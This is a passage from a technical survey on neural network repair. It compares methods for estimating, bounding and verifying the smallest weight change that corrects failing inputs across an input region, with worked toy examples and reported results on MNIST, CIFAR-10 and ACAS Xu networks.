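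With two labels, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᵈ), where d is the deficit without any required gap. The loss rises whenever the deficit rises, so the same input maximises both. With k labels, the loss on a misclassified input exceeds the largest deficit by at most log k. The loss does not measure how strongly the weights affect the scores, so maximising it leads to the wrong corner of the toy network's box under output-layer repair.

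The two searches agree if the denominator is the same everywhere, for example when only the output biases may change. They also agree for a network with two labels that scales its last hidden vector to a fixed length, if the repair is confined to the output layer and measured in L2. More generally, if the denominator lies between m and M throughout the region, the input with the largest deficit has an estimated cost of at least m/M times the highest. This ratio may be close to 1 in a small neighbourhood of one image, but close to 0 across a region that contains both faint and strong inputs.

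Yu and Gao look beyond the current activation pattern by representing each unit's on/off state as an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and penalising disagreement with the unit's actual state. This can help a search leave a poor local maximum of the loss, but the search still maximises loss rather than difficulty of repair, so the input it finds may be easy to repair.

One can instead maximise the ratio d/‖a‖∗ directly. For output-layer repair, this requires only the hidden values and ordinary gradients. For other layers, the slope of the denominator involves second derivatives, which automatic differentiation can compute with extra backward passes.

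### Ranking a pool of candidates

Researchers can also use the estimate to screen many failing inputs, collected from attacks, test failures and verifier counterexamples. They rank the inputs by the estimated size of the repair and solve the repair problem exactly only for those near the top. Khan and colleagues report that Goldberger and colleagues' tool took 30 seconds to find an output-layer change for a collision-avoidance network. At that speed, 10,000 inputs would take about three and a half days, while the top 100 would take 50 minutes.

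The number of candidates that need an exact solution depends on how far the estimate can fall below the true cost. If the true cost is never more than c times the estimate, the search can take candidates from the highest estimate down and stop when c times the next estimate is below the highest exact cost found so far. For the toy network's hidden layer, c is 2.5 when label 1 must lead. If the highest exact cost so far is 1, every candidate with an estimate above 0.4 still needs an exact solution. For a trained network, c is usually unknown. Solving a random sample of low-ranked candidates gives some idea of c and may reveal high-cost inputs whose estimates were too low.

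Which inputs are in the pool matters as much as how they are ranked. Attacks that look for the smallest successful input change usually stop just after the label changes, where the deficit is close to zero and almost no repair is needed. Attacks that continue to increase the loss produce better candidates. Some attacks also produce a narrow range of mistakes. Khan and colleagues measure how evenly adversarial images are spread across labels, from 0 for a single label to 1 for an even spread. On MNIST, one black-box attack scored 0.14, while the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the signs of the loss gradient, scored 0.95. A pool from the black-box attack could omit whole classes of errors that need large repairs.

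Even a perfect ranking cannot find a costlier input outside the pool.

### Alternating between attack and repair

Another approach is to attack the network, repair the input that the attack finds, and repeat the process on the repaired network. This is a reasonable way to improve a network, but it does not measure the worst-case repair size, because every repair after the first is measured from weights that are no longer θ. The procedure is also meant to find one set of weights that works for many inputs, whereas ρ(x) measures a separate repair from θ for each input.

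It may also never settle. Suppose that only the bias of v1 may change in the toy network, that ties are accepted, and that the correct label is 1 at (3, 4) and 2 at (1.5, 2). The original network is wrong only at (3, 4), where v1 is 4 below v2. Raising the bias by 4 corrects this but puts label 1 ahead by 2 at (1.5, 2). Lowering the bias by 2 corrects the second input but makes the first wrong again. The bias then alternates between 2 and 4, and every repair has size 2. The original network needed a repair of size 4 at (3, 4) and none at (1.5, 2).

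No single value of this bias corrects both inputs, so the cycle is unavoidable here. When one repair can correct all the inputs, counterexample-guided repair avoids such cycles by requiring each new repair to correct all the earlier inputs too.

Experiments suggest that one round often leaves many failures. After Khan and colleagues retrained networks on adversarial images from several attacks, 23 to 51 per cent of the attack images still fooled the networks, depending on the attack and dataset. WARP corrected every sentence on its list, but 31 to 56 per cent of unseen attacks still succeeded. New failures like these can go into the candidate pool if one measures their repair costs from the original weights.

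### Learning the repair cost or searching without gradients

If exact repairs are slow but possible to compute, a second network can learn to predict their size. *Neur2BiLO* (Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues, 2024) does this for general bilevel problems. It samples many leader decisions, solves the follower's problem for each and trains a ReLU network to predict the result. A mixed-integer solver then finds the decision with the best predicted value, and solving the follower's problem exactly for that decision gives its true value. For repair, the leader's decision would be the input x, and the network would predict ρ(x).

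If the prediction is never wrong by more than α, the chosen input's repair cost is within 2α of the worst case, because its repair cost may be up to α lower than predicted and the true worst input's may be up to α higher. Dumouchelle and colleagues note this guarantee for the version that predicts the leader's result. A second version predicts the follower's result and keeps the follower's variables and constraints in the programme. When the leader and follower share an objective, this version's error is at most 3α plus a term for gaps between the values the follower can achieve.

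These guarantees hold only if the error is bounded over the whole region, which a low average error on test inputs does not ensure. The repair cost has jumps, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce because it is continuous. Near a jump of height H, the prediction error must reach at least H/2, so the guarantee allows an error of at least H. Inputs with infinite repair cost need separate treatment. The solver will also tend to select inputs whose repair cost the model overestimates, as also happens when the inner solver is poor.

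Dumouchelle and colleagues designed Neur2BiLO for organisations that solve similar problems repeatedly, which makes the initial training worthwhile. One of their test problems was knapsack interdiction, in which the leader removes items and the follower packs the most valuable selection from the rest. *Graph4BiLO* (2026) uses one graph neural network for problems with 20 to 100 items and gets comparable results. However, encoding the network's ReLUs adds so many variables that larger problems become hard to solve. A model that predicts the repair cost of images would face a similar difficulty if it needed many ReLUs.

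Derivative-free search needs neither a learned model nor gradients. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the CMA-ES algorithm, which draws random candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. They search over weights to repair a network, not over inputs. CMA-ES struggles with very many variables, so they first identify a small set of neurons that contribute most to the fault.

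The same algorithm could search over inputs using only computed values of ρ(x), so its kinks would not matter much. But every candidate needs its own repair, and for 784 pixels the distribution's covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct entries. The approach is more practical when a few numbers describe the inputs, such as the brightness and rotation of an image.

### Cost, errors and access

The table compares the methods for searching from the original weights. "Too high" means that a method can overestimate the repair cost of the input it examines.

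| Method | Cost per candidate | Likely direction of error | Required access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | One forward pass and one backward pass per rival | Either | Weights and their gradients |
| Linear estimate, lengthened until the repair works | A few more forward passes | Too high | Weights and their gradients |
| Repeated quadratic programmes, as in WARP | Several programmes | Too high | Weights and values entering the repaired layer |
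| Attack converted into a first-layer change | One attack towards the wanted label | Too high | First-layer weights and, for most attacks, input gradients |
| Loss maximisation | One forward and one backward pass per step | Gives no repair cost and favours large deficits | Input gradients |
| Attack and repair in turn | One attack and one repair per round | Either, because the weights move | Permission to change the weights |
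| Learned model | Very low after training, which needs many exact repairs | Either, usually too high for the selected input | Exact repair costs for the training inputs |
| Derivative-free search over inputs | One repair | Same as the repair solver | Repair costs only |

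## Bounds and guarantees over a whole input region

A search can find an input with a high repair cost, but it cannot show that no other input in the region has a higher one. Showing that requires both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case repair cost. If the bounds are equal, the reported value is exact; otherwise, the gap between them limits its error.

### What certifies an answer

A lower bound L on the repair cost of a single input x₀ in X is also a lower bound on the worst case over X. L can come from the dual problem, from a Lipschitz constant that holds for the changed weights, or from a verifier that rules out every repair smaller than L.

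The upper bound needs a rule that assigns a valid repair δ(x) to every input in X. No input can then cost more than the largest of these repairs:

$$L \;\le\; \rho(x_0) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \rho(x) \;\le\; \sup_{x \in X} \|\delta(x)\|$$

The simplest rule applies the same weight change to every input in the region. The changed network has fixed weights, so an ordinary verification query can check whether the change corrects the whole region. A finer rule divides the region into cells and applies a different change in each.

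For the toy network's box, with output-layer repair, the L∞ norm and ties accepted, the dual problem at (2, 1) gives a lower bound of 1 on the worst-case repair cost. Raising both weights into v1 by 1 and lowering both weights into v2 by 1 changes the scores to 2·h1 and −2·h1. Since h1 is never negative, label 1 then wins or ties at every input, which gives an upper bound of 1. The worst-case repair cost is therefore 1.

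The proof of the lower bound covers all weight changes at one fixed input, and the proof of the upper bound covers all inputs under one fixed weight change, so neither contains a product of an unknown input and an unknown weight change. The lower bound can still be hard to prove when the repair may change several layers.

### One repair for each input or one for all

Let R(X) be the size of the smallest single weight change that repairs every input in X, or infinity if there is none. The worst-case repair cost never exceeds R(X). To prove this, take any change δ that repairs the whole region. It is a valid repair for each input separately, so ρ(x) ≤ ‖δ‖ for every x in X, and the largest ρ(x) is at most ‖δ‖ too. This holds for every such δ, however small, and therefore

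$$\max_{x \in X} \rho(x) \;\le\; R(X)$$

If no single change repairs the region, the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality still holds.

The gap can be as large as possible even in a model with one weight. Let f(x) = w·x with w = 0, and require an output of at least 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The first requirement holds only if w ≥ 1, and the second only if w ≤ −1. Changing w by 1 is enough to meet either requirement, but no value of w meets both. If the model also has a bias, initially 0, that the repair may change, a change of 1/2 in the L∞ norm is enough to correct either output. Raising the bias to 1 corrects both, and no smaller change does.

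The watermark experiments by Goldberger and colleagues show a gap of this kind in a trained network. Removing all 100 watermarks together took almost six times the L∞ weight change that the hardest single one needed. Most of the increase was already present in sets of 25, which needed 1.86 on average, compared with 2.05 for sets of 50 and 2.18 for all 100. Removing all 100 left the network with about 5 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits. In the L1 norm, sets of five needed 118 on average and up to 260, although no single watermark needed more than 36. The watermarks have different labels, so a weight change that helps remove one can make another harder to remove.

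This conflict can disappear when the same label is correct throughout X. Suppose also that only the output layer may change, the norm is L∞, and the features feeding that layer come from ReLUs. Let M be the worst-case repair cost, assumed finite. Raising every weight into the correct label by M and lowering every weight into the other labels by M improves the correct label's lead over every rival by 2M·Σh(x) at each input x. By the output-layer formula, the largest deficit at x is at most 2ρ(x)·Σh(x), which is no more than 2M·Σh(x). The change therefore repairs every input in the region, so R(X) is at most M. R(X) also cannot be less than M, so the two costs are equal.

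The proof depends on non-negative features, because then no input benefits from moving a weight in the opposite direction. In the one-weight model, the feature is x itself, which can be negative.

The result also fails when the region has two target labels. In the toy box, if label 1 is correct where x2 is below 0.5 and label 2 is correct elsewhere, the worst-case input needs a change of size 5/9. Any one change that repairs the whole box must make the two scores equal throughout it, and the smallest such change has size 1. This counts as a repair only because ties are acceptable. If the correct label had to score strictly higher, no single change would repair the whole box.

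### Branch and bound on the repair cost

When one repair for the whole region is too expensive, smaller regions may give a better bound. A branch-and-bound search divides the region only where it needs to:

1. For each cell C, find an upper bound U(C) on the cost of every input in it. One option is the size of a weight change that a verifier has shown to repair the whole cell.
2. Choose one or more inputs in the cell and prove lower bounds on their repair costs. Keep the largest lower bound found in any cell so far, L.
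3. Discard each cell with U(C) ≤ L, because no input in it can cost more than one already known.
4. Split the remaining cell with the largest upper bound and return to step 1.
5. Stop when no cells remain or when the largest remaining upper bound exceeds L by less than a chosen tolerance.

We can illustrate the splitting in the toy box with a cruder upper bound than a joint repair, namely the largest deficit in the cell divided by twice the smallest sum of hidden values. The two extremes may occur at different inputs, so this bound is loose on large cells. The search has already found (2, 1), which gives L = 1.

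| Splits so far | Remaining x1 | Remaining x2 | Upper bound of remaining cell | Upper bound of half just discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1.67 | – |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2 to 2.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |

Each split allows the search to discard half of the remaining area. After five splits, the worst-case cost must lie between 1 and 1.08.

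In a closed, bounded region with one rule for correct outputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds closes as the cells shrink if, for every input x and every ε > 0, some change no larger than ρ(x) + ε satisfies the rule with room to spare. Because the scores vary continuously with the input, the same change also repairs all inputs close to x. Each small enough cell therefore has a single change that repairs all its inputs and is no larger than the worst-case value of ρ plus ε. If the rule also allows equality, the condition makes ρ continuous, and the largest exact value of ρ at the cells' centres approaches the worst case from below. In practice, the solvers have to find repairs and lower bounds that are nearly this good.

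An input that no permitted change can correct violates the condition. The cell containing it never gets a finite upper bound, so the search keeps splitting cells around that input. If the search proves that such an input exists, for example when the linear programme for an output-layer repair has no solution, then the worst-case cost is infinite and the search can stop.

The number of cells is a more common obstacle. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce about 10²³⁶ cells, so a search over images must either split only a few coordinates or divide the region another way, such as by which ReLUs are on.

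This scheme combines known techniques, and it is unclear whether anyone has implemented it for repair size. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRepair, a tool that also splits an input region and verifies the parts. However, ProRepair looks for one network that is correct on all the parts, and does not calculate how large a repair any single input needs.

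### Counterexample-guided repair

A joint repair for a region has to satisfy infinitely many requirements, one for each input. Counterexample-guided repair starts with a short list of failing inputs. It finds the smallest change to the original weights that corrects every input on the list, then uses a verifier to check whether the changed network still fails anywhere in the region. If the verifier finds a failing input, the method adds it to the list and repeats the process, starting again from the original weights.

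The size of the repair never decreases from round to round, because each new input adds a requirement. It is always a lower bound on R(X), but it can exceed the worst-case repair cost. A valid lower bound on the worst-case cost requires solving the repair problem separately for each input on the list. If the loop finishes, the size of its last repair is an upper bound on the worst-case cost.

When the two costs coincide, the loop solves the worst-case problem directly. In the toy box, the loop starts from (4, 1), where the smallest repair changes all four output weights by 5/9. Label 1 then has its largest remaining deficit at (2, 1). Correcting both inputs takes a change of size 1, and the verifier finds no further failure. These are the steps of Dinkelbach's method, which earlier solved the same example as a maximisation over inputs.

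Goldberger and colleagues ran the loop on their collision-avoidance network, from the ACAS Xu family, and minimised the L1 norm of changes to the last layer. The first two repairs each changed a single weight and the third changed two, all by only a few thousandths. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modified network. That network no longer had some of the original violations, but it had not been proved safe on the rest of the region. The three repairs therefore give no upper bound on the size of the worst-case repair.

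Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask whether such loops must stop. They treat repair as robust optimisation, in which a solution has to satisfy a constraint for every value of an uncertain quantity, here the input. Each round solves a relaxed problem with finitely many of these constraints. The relaxed problem's minimum objective value is no higher than the full problem's, so an optimal solution to the relaxed problem that also satisfies the remaining constraints is optimal for the full problem. If each round is solved exactly, the result is therefore a smallest joint repair whenever the loop stops.

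Whether it stops depends on the model, the region and the counterexamples the verifier returns. The table gives Boetius and colleagues' results.

| Model | Input region | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in its inputs | Closed convex polytope | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst violation, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Unknown |
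| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any, even a linear model | Bounded or unbounded | Any violation | No |

The two positive results, which assume linear output requirements, hold because the worst violation occurs at a corner of the region, and there are only finitely many corners to add to the list. In a network with hidden layers, the worst input can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair. The proof for unbounded regions uses a network whose weights and counterexamples grow without limit.

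The last row has a simple example. A model outputs θ − x, starting from θ = 0, and its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The repair cost of x is x itself, so the worst-case cost is 1. If the verifier returns x = 1 first, one repair is enough. But it may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2 without reaching it. Each repair raises θ just enough to correct the latest input, so the loop never ends. The repair costs of these inputs approach 1/2, and using that limit as an estimate of the worst-case cost would give half the true value.

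Requiring a small margin ε in the repair step prevents this in a bounded region. The argument is standard and does not depend on the results in the table. Suppose some single change gives every input in the region this margin, and each round finds the smallest change that gives it to the inputs on the list. Each round's change is then no larger than the one for the whole region, so the weights stay bounded, and one constant K limits how fast the margin can vary with the input in any round. A new counterexample has a negative margin, while every listed input has at least ε, so it lies at least ε/K from all of them. A bounded region holds only finitely many points with that spacing, so the loop can find only finitely many counterexamples.

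In the example with θ − x, a margin of 0.1 makes θ rise by more than 0.1 in every round, so the loop stops within ten rounds with θ no higher than 1.1. For a network with many inputs, the number of points that fit may be enormous, so the loop is guaranteed to stop, but not within a practical time.

Experiments suggest that finding the worst violation is often not worth the extra time. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with ones that find the worst, using repair problems for four kinds of network, including 50 for MNIST and 34 for ACAS Xu. Finding the worst violation usually reduced the number of repair rounds, but on the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks it usually took longer overall. The MNIST repairs were considerably faster when they started with a gradient attack and used the verifier only when the attack found nothing more. The attack was about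 ten times as fast as the verifier and could find larger violations. The repair tool trains the network under constraints, so these timings may not apply to searches for the smallest weight change.

### Provable repair of whole regions

Some methods repair every point of a region without finding the failures one by one. Sotoudeh and Thakur do this for decoupled networks, whose activation patterns stay the same during a repair. Their method cuts the region along the boundaries between activation patterns. Each piece is a polytope on which the scores are linear in the input, so a linear requirement holds throughout the piece if it holds at the corners. One linear programme then finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that corrects the corners of all the pieces, which the paper calls key points.

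In the paper's small example, a network with one input must produce outputs between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The activation pattern changes at x = 1, so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with x = 1 counted once for each side. The original output at x = 1 is −1. Changing one first-layer weight by 0.2 brings the whole interval within the limits, and this is the smallest such change to that layer in the L1 norm. A short calculation from the paper's equations shows that repairing x = 1 alone also takes a change of 0.2. Since the repair for the whole interval also repairs each point in it, no point needs a larger change, and the worst case on this interval is 0.2 for this layer of the decoupled network.

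Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to an MNIST network with 88,010 parameters. They required the network to give the right label along 100 straight lines, each from a clean digit to a foggy version of it. The lines produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the third layer took 18 seconds and repairing the second took 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the linear programme. The second-layer repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 42.9 percentage points and reduced accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points.

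They also repaired an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters. Its safety property covers a five-dimensional region, but for networks of this size the algorithm for finding the activation patterns was practical only in one or two dimensions. They therefore repaired the network on ten randomly chosen planes that contained violations. The planes gave over 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21.2 seconds. They could repair only the last layer, because the linear programme had no solution for any other layer. The property allows either of two turning advisories, which a linear programme cannot express directly, so they required whichever of the two had scored higher in the original network. This requirement is stricter than the property, so the smallest change that meets it may be larger than necessary.

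The repaired network behaved correctly everywhere on the ten planes. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations elsewhere and introduced no errors at 5,466 points that had been correct. The other 290 violations remained, so the network still did not satisfy the full safety property. Changing the last layer of a decoupled network has the same effect as changing the last layer of the ordinary network. The size of this repair is therefore an upper bound on the last-layer change needed for the worst-case input on the ten planes, but not for the worst-case input in the full region.

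ProRepair can handle regions with more dimensions because it does not list their corners. It divides a network into early layers, which compute features, and later layers, which turn the features into scores. The preimage is the set of all features that the later layers turn into an acceptable output. Computing it exactly is impractical, so Ma and colleagues search for a small box of features inside it, starting from the features of a failing input. They then train only the early layers until the input's features fall inside the box.

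To repair a whole region, ProRepair first uses linear bounds on the network's outputs to look for a badly failing input. After repairing it, the tool tries to verify the region and splits any part that fails verification into two. To choose which coordinate to split, it multiplies the width of each coordinate's range by that coordinate's estimated influence on the violated requirements. The loop continues until every part passes or there are more than 10,000 parts.

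Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated another safety property. It repaired all 36, taking 4.4 seconds on average and about 21 seconds for the slowest. APRNN, an earlier tool that enumerates corners, repaired only eight. The final number of parts ranged from 22 to 445. When ProRepair always split the widest range instead of using its usual rule for choosing where to split, it repaired 34 networks and needed more than twice as many steps on average.

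| Method | Network | Region | Successful repairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | MNIST, 88,010 parameters | 100 lines | All lines together | 18 seconds or 11 minutes, depending on the layer |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | ACAS Xu, 13,350 parameters | Ten planes | All planes together | 21.2 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | ACAS Xu | Full region of a safety property | 36 of 36 networks | 4.4 seconds on average |
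| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 image classifier | Boxes in 160 dimensions | 41 of 50 | 2.1 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST image classifier | All 784 pixels, each within 0.001 | 49 of 50 | Not given |

The linear programme finds the smallest repair to one layer and can prove that a layer has no repair. ProRepair guarantees that the repaired network is correct, but its training step does not penalise the size of the weight change. The size of its repair is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case repair cost, possibly a very loose one, and a failed run does not show that the region is hard to repair. The MNIST result also concerns very small neighbourhoods of individual images, while a search for the image that needs the largest repair would usually cover a far larger region.

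### The reach of verifiers

Except in the simplest cases, these guarantees depend on a verifier. Complete verifiers eventually return either a proof or a counterexample, while incomplete ones are faster but sometimes return neither. Ma and colleagues write that complete verifiers based on constraint solvers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, while incomplete verifiers can handle about 100,000. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the difficulty of a query also depends on the size of the region and how close the network comes to violating the requirement.

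Incomplete verifiers usually replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −5 and 5, the upper line is (z + 5)/2. At z = 0, this line allows an output of 2.5, although the true output is 0. If the verifier considers negative and positive values of z separately, the ReLU is linear in each case and the error disappears. Branch-and-bound verifiers therefore split a query whenever their bounds are too loose, either by dividing the input region or by fixing a ReLU as on or off. Fixing every ReLU makes the bounds exact, but the number of cases can double with each one.

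An incomplete verifier gives a valid bound on the repair size whenever it succeeds. If it proves that one weight change corrects every input in a cell, the size of that change is an upper bound for the cell. If it proves that no change up to size r corrects a particular input, r is a lower bound. When it fails, the search can try a smaller cell or a complete verifier.

Both counterexample-guided repair and branch and bound verify many networks that differ only slightly in their weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses this similarity to reuse work between proofs. Its tool, IVAN, stores the splits from the first proof as a tree and starts the next verification from the cases at the ends of the branches. It calculates new bounds for each case, so the new proof doesn't depend on the old one still holding, and it further splits any case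 that no longer passes. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time and prioritises those that worked well.

In the paper's example, verifying a network with four ReLUs from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Reusing the tree reduces this to five, and removing the unhelpful splits reduces it to three. The tree refers to the network's ReLUs, not its weights, so it can still be used after the weights change if the architecture stays the same.

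Ugare and colleagues report average speed-ups of 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks, with a maximum of 43 times. Old proofs should remain useful after updates as small as the last-layer repairs of a few thousandths in the unfinished ACAS Xu run. At the ACAS Xu average, a four-day verification would take about one day. That would help a loop with many rounds, but the first verification must still finish without an earlier proof to reuse.
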